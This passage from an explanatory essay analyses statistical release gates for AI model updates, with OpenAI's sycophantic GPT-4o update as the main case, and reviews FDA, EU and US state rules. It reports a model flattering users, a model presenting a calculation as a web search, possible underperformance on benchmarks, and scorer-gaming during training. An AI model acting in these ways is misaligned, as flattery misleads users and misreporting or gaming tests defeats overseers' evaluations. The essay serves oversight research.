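A frequentist gate might require users to prefer the candidate to the baseline. If they choose the candidate's answer in 55% of 1,000 side-by-side comparisons, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 52.4%, so the gate accepts the update. With 100,000 comparisons and the same share, the bound rises to 54.7%. If users prefer the new answers partly because of the flattery, more data only strengthens the case for approval. Under the gate's definition, this isn't a false acceptance, because the candidate meets the stated requirement.

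The record supports part of this analysis, since OpenAI's measured results were good and no release test tracked sycophancy. But OpenAI's two accounts give no sample sizes, error rates or thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether the A/B test was statistically valid or whether any formal rule determined the decision.

How often users return is a doubtful measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. But a gate that favors updates that increase return visits would count a user's growing dependence as an improvement.

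### Putting a number on the testers' unease

A Bayesian gate could have used the testers' remarks if OpenAI had a rule for weighing them. Suppose 4% of updates make the model seriously sycophantic, and testers object to 60% of those updates and 15% of the others. An objection then multiplies the odds of serious sycophancy by 4, raising its probability from 4% to 14%. A gate that requires 95% confidence that an update is free of serious sycophancy would reject this one. If testers objected to 50% of the other updates instead of 15%, an objection would multiply the odds by only 1.2. The probability would rise to just 4.8%, and the gate would accept the update.

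There also needs to be a rule for interpreting the user trial. OpenAI treated its result as a reason to release the update, but if people enjoy flattery, a sycophantic update is more likely to do well in a trial. Suppose 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of others win their trials. A win then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5. This raises the probability from 14%, after the objection in the first example, to 20%, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent given whether the update is sycophantic.

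All of these rates are invented, and OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate them. The company could have defended a prior above 4%, since its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In March, its leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. This evidence could have informed a posterior, but whether a Bayesian gate would have rejected HH is conjecture.

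### A worst case over measures

The uncertainty sets in earlier sections mostly contained environments. A developer can also be unsure which measure of success is the right one. Let R be a set of measures, and let J_r be performance according to measure r. A worst-case gate could require

J_r(π₁, M) − J_r(π₀, M) ≥ 0, for every r in R.

HH probably passes if R contains only user ratings and test scores in math and coding, but probably fails if R also contains a score that falls when the model flatters people, since OpenAI described the update as noticeably more sycophantic. Ratings from a group of users who dislike flattery could serve as such a score. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as HH came out, so separate results for different kinds of users might have revealed the problem before release. OpenAI hasn't published such a breakdown, so this is also conjecture.

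Even with the right measure, an average can hide a high rate of sycophancy on some topics. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, on conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude would meet a 10% limit on average but not in the worst case over topics.

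All three definitions of safety depend on the surplus s(M), so they cover only the harms someone has included in it. The Model Spec named sycophancy, but the release process had no measure for it, so whoever weighed the testers' remarks against the numbers had to decide.

### Measuring sycophancy after the incident

OpenAI added the missing measure of sycophancy for its next default model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal during training. If the same scorer produced the evaluation results, the lower score may partly reflect the model learning to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects.

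An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor and pushed back more, but the model still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn in the audit's conversations. ChatGPT-5 therefore passes a test that compares it with its predecessor but might fail one that sets a fixed limit on sycophancy. The audit also compared its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another group's from August. Both sets of results came through OpenAI's API, but the model's balance of good and bad behavior had reversed.

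As *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes, the last fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has made available dates from November 2024, so outsiders can't rerun tests on HH or GG.

### Looking for failures that nobody has named

OpenAI has kept adding to the list of problems it measures. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a more general method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with the old model, remove its last response and have the candidate write a new one. Automatic graders then estimate how often the candidate would misbehave in each of 20 categories, which include emotional reliance but not sycophancy.

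Williams and colleagues also try to limit how common unknown kinds of misbehavior could be, using about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 after its release. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 responses would appear about 20 times in this sample, and the probability that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there are at most ten unknown kinds this common, the probability that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%, by the union bound. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior.

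This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence is one earlier case, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result as a search. The audit would have caught this before release. Flattery in HH was probably so common that even a small sample would have contained many examples, so a larger sample would not have helped unless the audit treated flattery as a failure.

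The forecasts for known categories can be badly wrong too. Under the previous model, graders found problems with emotional reliance in 12.6 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. Anyone using the forecast to decide whether to release the model would have expected a small improvement, but the rate more than doubled.

The simulation generates only one new response per conversation, but OpenAI partly blamed the April failure on not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also warns that the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

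Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons.

### The cost of more requirements

Adding requirements also makes a gate reject more acceptable updates. If an acceptable update has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 36% chance of passing all of them. Raising that to 90% requires a power of about 99.5% on each test, which takes roughly 60% more data per test.

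OpenAI found that the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o did significantly worse on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the latter failures to be of low severity. A gate that forbade any significant decline would have rejected this model, which also reduced sycophancy by about two thirds. Non-inferiority margins can prevent such rejections, but someone must then decide how much more hateful content to accept in return for less sycophancy, and none of the three definitions of safety helps with that decision.

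People also disagree about which updates are good. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model cold, and their protests led the company to restore GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The number of daily users is similar to the measure that had favored HH.

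## What regulators ask to see when an AI system changes

OpenAI chose its own requirements for the GPT-4o update, ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. By contrast, a medical device manufacturer in the United States must normally apply to the FDA again before selling a new version if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

A manufacturer that retrains its medical device software every few months would ordinarily have to keep applying to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

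### A plan approved in advance

FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced the 2024 version, which sets out the statistical expectations in detail. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same required contents and worked examples in the 2025 text.

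A plan has three parts:

- The *Description of Modifications* lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same change.
- The *Modification Protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also states which results count as passing.
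- The *Impact Assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

A plan may cover better performance from retraining, new sources of input data, or tuning for a particular group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number that the manufacturer can test. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for those updates.

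The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Analysis of skin lesions | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use of heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
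| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Detection of misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to increase sensitivity | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The changes in the last column aren't necessarily worse. The new alarm, for instance, detects instability as well as the old one and can also predict it. It needs a new application because nobody had agreed how to test predictions. A plan therefore works a little like a certified region, within which the developer can update freely. But the plan only describes its boundary in words and doesn't prove that updates inside it are safe, so each update must still pass a test.

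The FDA's advice isn't binding, but a manufacturer has to follow a plan once the agency has authorized it. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product.

### What the tests must show

The protocol should name the measures of performance, the statistical tests and the results needed to pass before any retraining starts. The FDA also expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. In the alarm example, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's. Because every version is compared with the same original, bio-creep can't lower sensitivity by more than that margin unless a test wrongly passes a version.

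A device can still lose earlier gains when each update is compared with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a plan allows a loss of five percentage points in both comparisons. The original device has a sensitivity of 80%, and good updates raise it to 90%. Three later updates could then lower it to 85%, 80% and 75%. All three would pass, because each is within five points of the version before it and none is more than five points below the original. The BAC gate described earlier, which compares a candidate with every approved version, would block the second and third of these updates.

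The 2024 text has no error control for a series of updates. It doesn't set a significance level for each test, a limit on total error across the plan, or a maximum number of attempts. Over five years of monthly updates, separate tests at the 5% level could pass as many as three unsafe versions on average. The Impact Assessment must discuss the cumulative effect of all the changes, but that discussion doesn't limit false acceptances. A manufacturer could still propose alpha-spending or a similar method, and an FDA reviewer could ask for one.

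If a candidate fails a test for a reason that the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and drop the change. If an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, the manufacturer may test again. This is reasonable when a server crashed during the test, but repeated testing also gives an unsafe candidate more chances to pass. With three attempts at a 5% test, each with fresh data, its probability of passing can be as high as 14%. The risk therefore depends on how strictly the manufacturer decides which failures justify a retest.

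The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep developers from learning about the test set when they reuse it. It doesn't recommend a method, though the corrections for reuse that Feng and colleagues developed would be one answer.

Of the three definitions, the plan is closest to the frequentist one, since it relies on tests with passing criteria fixed in advance, but it lacks the number δ that would turn those tests into a guarantee. The phone camera example has a worst-case element, because the minimum camera standard defines a set of acceptable phones, but the manufacturer tests particular phones and doesn't prove anything about the whole set.

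Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for an update. The FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the test methods and the required performance, and that labels describe the current version's performance and test data. The manufacturer keeps the records of failed candidates in its own files. When it later applies for some other change, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan. So in many cases, no one outside the company will have checked the calculation used to approve an update.

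Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, issued a draft for comment, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025). The final version, published the following August, covers only changes in software, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

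### Legal tests of equivalence

For most new medical devices that the FDA reviews, the manufacturer gains access to the US market by showing *substantial equivalence* to a device already sold there, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or make it less safe or effective than the predicate.

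The manufacturer of the predicate may have compared it with a still older device, so bio-creep can occur along the chain. Congress prevented one form of this by requiring that, if the predicate has a change control plan, a rival manufacturer compare its product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. But the reference can still change, because once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, that version can serve as a predicate too.

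French law applies a similar test to railways, metros and trams. Under the GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"), a new or substantially modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones. Because the test applies to overall safety, it permits trade-offs between hazards. Suppose a signaling system is expected to allow ten serious injuries a year from collisions and two from faulty doors. A replacement expected to allow six from collisions and five from doors would pass because the total falls from 12 to 11, even though door injuries more than double. This replacement would fail under the acceptability graph that Feng and colleagues use for medical software if the graph's margin for each kind of harm were small.

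Both laws define safety by comparison with a baseline, but neither states how certain that comparison must be. In the notation of the nuclear example, they require θ₁ ≤ θ₀ but don't set the confidence c. Any of the three definitions can therefore be used to judge whether an update meets the equivalence requirement. A manufacturer could use a frequentist test or a Bayesian posterior, or show that the new system is no worse in every situation on an agreed list.

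### How the FDA examines a prior

The FDA has given much more thought to probabilities of this kind in drug trials. In January 2026 it published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* for public comment. The draft covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines, not AI. The agency still calls it a draft in its short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

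A trial can succeed under the draft if

P(d > a | data) > c

where d is the effect of the treatment, a is the smallest effect that counts, and c is the required probability. If d were an update's surplus and a were zero, this would be the posterior guarantee, with c in place of 1 − δ.

The developer must choose and justify the prior before the trial begins. In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, agency statistician James Travis says developers should start with a systematic search for all relevant evidence and give a reason for using or leaving out each source. They should not leave out evidence that casts doubt on the treatment. Earlier data used to support approval should ideally be as good as data from a large final-stage trial. Travis gives the example of REBYOTA, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. Its final trial formally included results from an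 earlier, smaller one.

The threshold c can be set in two ways. One is to simulate the trial many times with a treatment that doesn't work, and raise c until the trial succeeds in no more than, say, 2.5% of simulations. The decision rule is then both Bayesian and frequentist. In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, the statistician Kert Viele writes that most Bayesian trials at the FDA have used this approach. The other way is to treat the posterior probability of a benefit as correct and agree on how high it has to be, which requires the FDA and the developer to agree that the prior is right.

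In the example of 200 test tasks, the gate with the optimistic prior, Beta(1, 49), accepted 12% of candidates just over the 5% limit. Under the first approach, the developer has to bring that error rate below 5% by raising the required posterior probability from 0.95 to about 0.99. The gate then accepts at most four failures instead of six, the same as the ordinary test without a prior. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the two numbers in a Beta prior act like counts of earlier observations. This prior therefore counts as 50 earlier tasks with one failure, and the error limit has cancelled their influence on the decision.

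Viele gives the main objection to combining the frequentist and Bayesian definitions. With an informative prior, the error rate is highest in the cases that the earlier evidence makes least likely, so a strict limit on that highest rate conflicts with the reason for using the evidence. In practice, the FDA and the developer often negotiate a somewhat higher error rate. Ji reports a criticism from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works, not the error rate of a procedure. The counterargument is that an error rate is still informative to a regulator who distrusts the developer's prior.

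The draft has a further safeguard for trials that rely directly on the posterior. Developers can simulate the trial under *design priors*, which represent what other reasonable people might believe, while still analyzing the data with the agreed prior. The table shows these simulations for the optimistic gate, with candidates drawn from the optimistic prior in the first two rows and from the sceptical prior, Beta(5, 45), in the last two.

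| Where candidates really come from | Posterior required by the gate | Candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic prior | 0.95 | 79% | 0.4% |
| Optimistic prior | 0.99 | 67% | 0.1% |
| Sceptical prior | 0.95 | 4% | 19% |
| Sceptical prior | 0.99 | 2% | 8% |

The gate is safer than it needs to be if the developer's prior is right, but if the sceptic's is right, nearly a fifth of the accepted updates are unsafe, even though each was given at least a 95% probability of being safe. A regulator who sees both results can decide whether the sceptic's view is plausible enough to matter. Comparing the two priors is a looser version of the conservative method for nuclear software, which searches for the worst prior that fits the stated beliefs.

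The FDA wants to see a trial's prior, success criteria and simulated behavior before the trial begins. Ji adds that developers should submit their code and software versions, and sometimes the random seeds, so that reviewers can repeat the analysis. But reviewers can't determine whether the prior was reasonable by repeating the analysis. Viele worries that two experts may demand different priors from two companies, and that a new reviewer may reject a prior that an earlier one accepted.

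### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own version of the change control plan. Before selling a *high-risk* AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show the system meets requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself.

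Under the EU AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

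None of the three definitions appears in these rules. Like an FDA plan, the exemption allows updates within a boundary without new approval. But the Act doesn't require a test against the original or previous version, a non-inferiority margin or an error rate. Technical standards may add such details, and a careful provider could include a full statistical gate in its documentation.

Under the definition, an unplanned change is substantial only if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider has to test the new version to know whether compliance is affected, but the definition also leaves the provider to judge how strong the evidence must be. A provider that runs a small test and finds no significant difference might conclude that nothing has changed, which is the weakness of difference tests described earlier.

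The Act originally applied most of these rules from August 2, 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Most systems already on sale when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Their providers therefore have a reason to describe updates as minor or to delay useful ones.

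### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they assess *systemic risks* such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

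Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is *similarly safe or safer* compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. To qualify, broadly, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences in design or safeguards that would be expected to increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.

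The benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so lower scores are better. A single benchmark with a clearly higher score is enough to disqualify the model, which makes the rule close to the worst case over measures discussed for GPT-4o. However, the rule uses measured scores, which are uncertain.

The margin of error therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the developer runs 20 independent benchmarks on an exact copy of the reference model. The copy has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on each one, so with no margin it would pass all 20 about once in a million attempts. If both models answer about half the questions correctly, a margin of two standard errors of the difference in scores would allow an increase of 1.4 percentage points on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, but 14 points on one with 100. A developer could then make the test easier to pass by choosing smaller benchmarks. An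 increase of 14 points is presumably not "negligible", but the Code doesn't set a numerical limit.

An auditor with access to both models could rerun the benchmarks, but would find it harder to check whether the developer chose the right ones, or whether a model performs worse on a benchmark than it would for a determined user. The other two conditions depend on what the developer knows and foresees.

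Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to verify, but compute is a poor measure of how much an update changes behavior. Adjustments like those behind the GPT-4o update, if made to another company's model, would probably use far less compute than the threshold.

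### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI models. One of them, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

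These larger developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. The law lets each developer write its own rule for this. An outsider could check whether a developer should have published a report if the rule were precise, such as a set increase on a named benchmark, but not if the developer only promised to use expert judgment.

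The law doesn't adopt any of the three definitions of a safe update, but California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a developer committed in its framework to testing every update at the 1% level, an unreported test could become a legal violation. That risk gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

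How much such an audit can reveal about updates depends on the developer's records. If a developer changes its model every month, the average update will be about half a year old by the time of an annual audit, and later versions will have replaced most of the updates. As with the BAC gate, the auditor can repeat the original comparisons only if the developer has kept the old versions and a full record of tests. An auditor who has only a report on each released model can check that the developer published what it had to, but can't estimate how often the developer's gate makes mistakes.

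All three laws mainly address catastrophic harm. California's definition covers only risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that flatters its users is unlikely to meet that definition, so the GPT-4o update could have passed even a perfect audit under these laws.

### What an auditor could recompute

None of these regimes gives an outsider everything needed to check an update, but each definition of safety makes different things checkable.

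For a frequentist gate, an auditor can recalculate a confidence bound from the raw results in minutes. The bound means little if the developer tested many candidates and reported only the one that passed, and the auditor cannot tell from the report whether this happened. A developer could remove this doubt by registering each candidate with a third party before testing it. The auditor could also test the gate directly by submitting versions deliberately made slightly unsafe. If the gate rejected 59 such versions in a row, the auditor could be 95% confident that it accepts unsafe candidates of that kind less than about 5% of the time. This would not show how the gate handles faults that nobody thought to introduce.

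With a Bayesian gate, the auditor can replace the developer's prior with another and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a candidate fails 6 of 200 tasks and the limit is again 5%. The probability that it meets the limit is 0.88 under the uniform prior and 0.97 under the optimistic one. If the gate requires 0.95, a developer who chooses the prior after the test can turn a rejection into an acceptance without any error in the arithmetic. The auditor can detect this with a dated copy of the prior, but the date won't help if the developer expected a mediocre result and chose an optimistic prior from the start. The auditor therefore also has to examine the evidence for the prior and the record of earlier predictions.

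A worst-case gate uses no probabilities, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to report them honestly. If the set of cases it covers is a list of situations, the auditor can run the candidate in each one. If the set is a mathematical region, the auditor can check the proof or the program that computed the bound. But the result depends on the limits of the set. In the example with hard and routine tasks, a developer could have passed the rejected update by lowering the largest assumed share of hard tasks from 60% to 50%. The auditor can challenge that limit by comparing it with usage logs and past incidents, or by adding situations of their own.

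The frequentist and Bayesian gates also depend on test data that the developer's staff haven't seen. Publishing the test tasks lets outsiders repeat the calculation, but it also lets the developer train the next candidate on them. An auditor could keep a test set private and release only a verdict on each candidate, as in the methods for reusing test data.

| Definition | What the developer must fix in advance | What an auditor can recompute | What rests on judgment | How a developer could game it |
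|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | The requirement and margin, the reference version, the test, the sample size or stopping rule, and the error budget for the series | The confidence bound, and the error budget used so far if there is a record of every candidate | Whether the test cases resemble real use, and how many errors are tolerable | Leave failed tests unreported, find excuses to test again, or tune candidates to the test data |
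| Bayesian | The requirement, the prior and the evidence for it, the model of the data, and the required probability | The posterior under the developer's prior or any other, and error rates in simulations | Whether the prior fairly represents the evidence, and how to weigh doubtful sources | Choose a convenient prior, or leave out earlier results that cast doubt on the update |
| Worst case | The requirement, the uncertainty set, and the method for finding the worst case | The result in each listed situation, or the proof that covers the whole set | Whether the set includes every situation that matters | Draw a narrow set, or remove a situation once the candidate fails in it |
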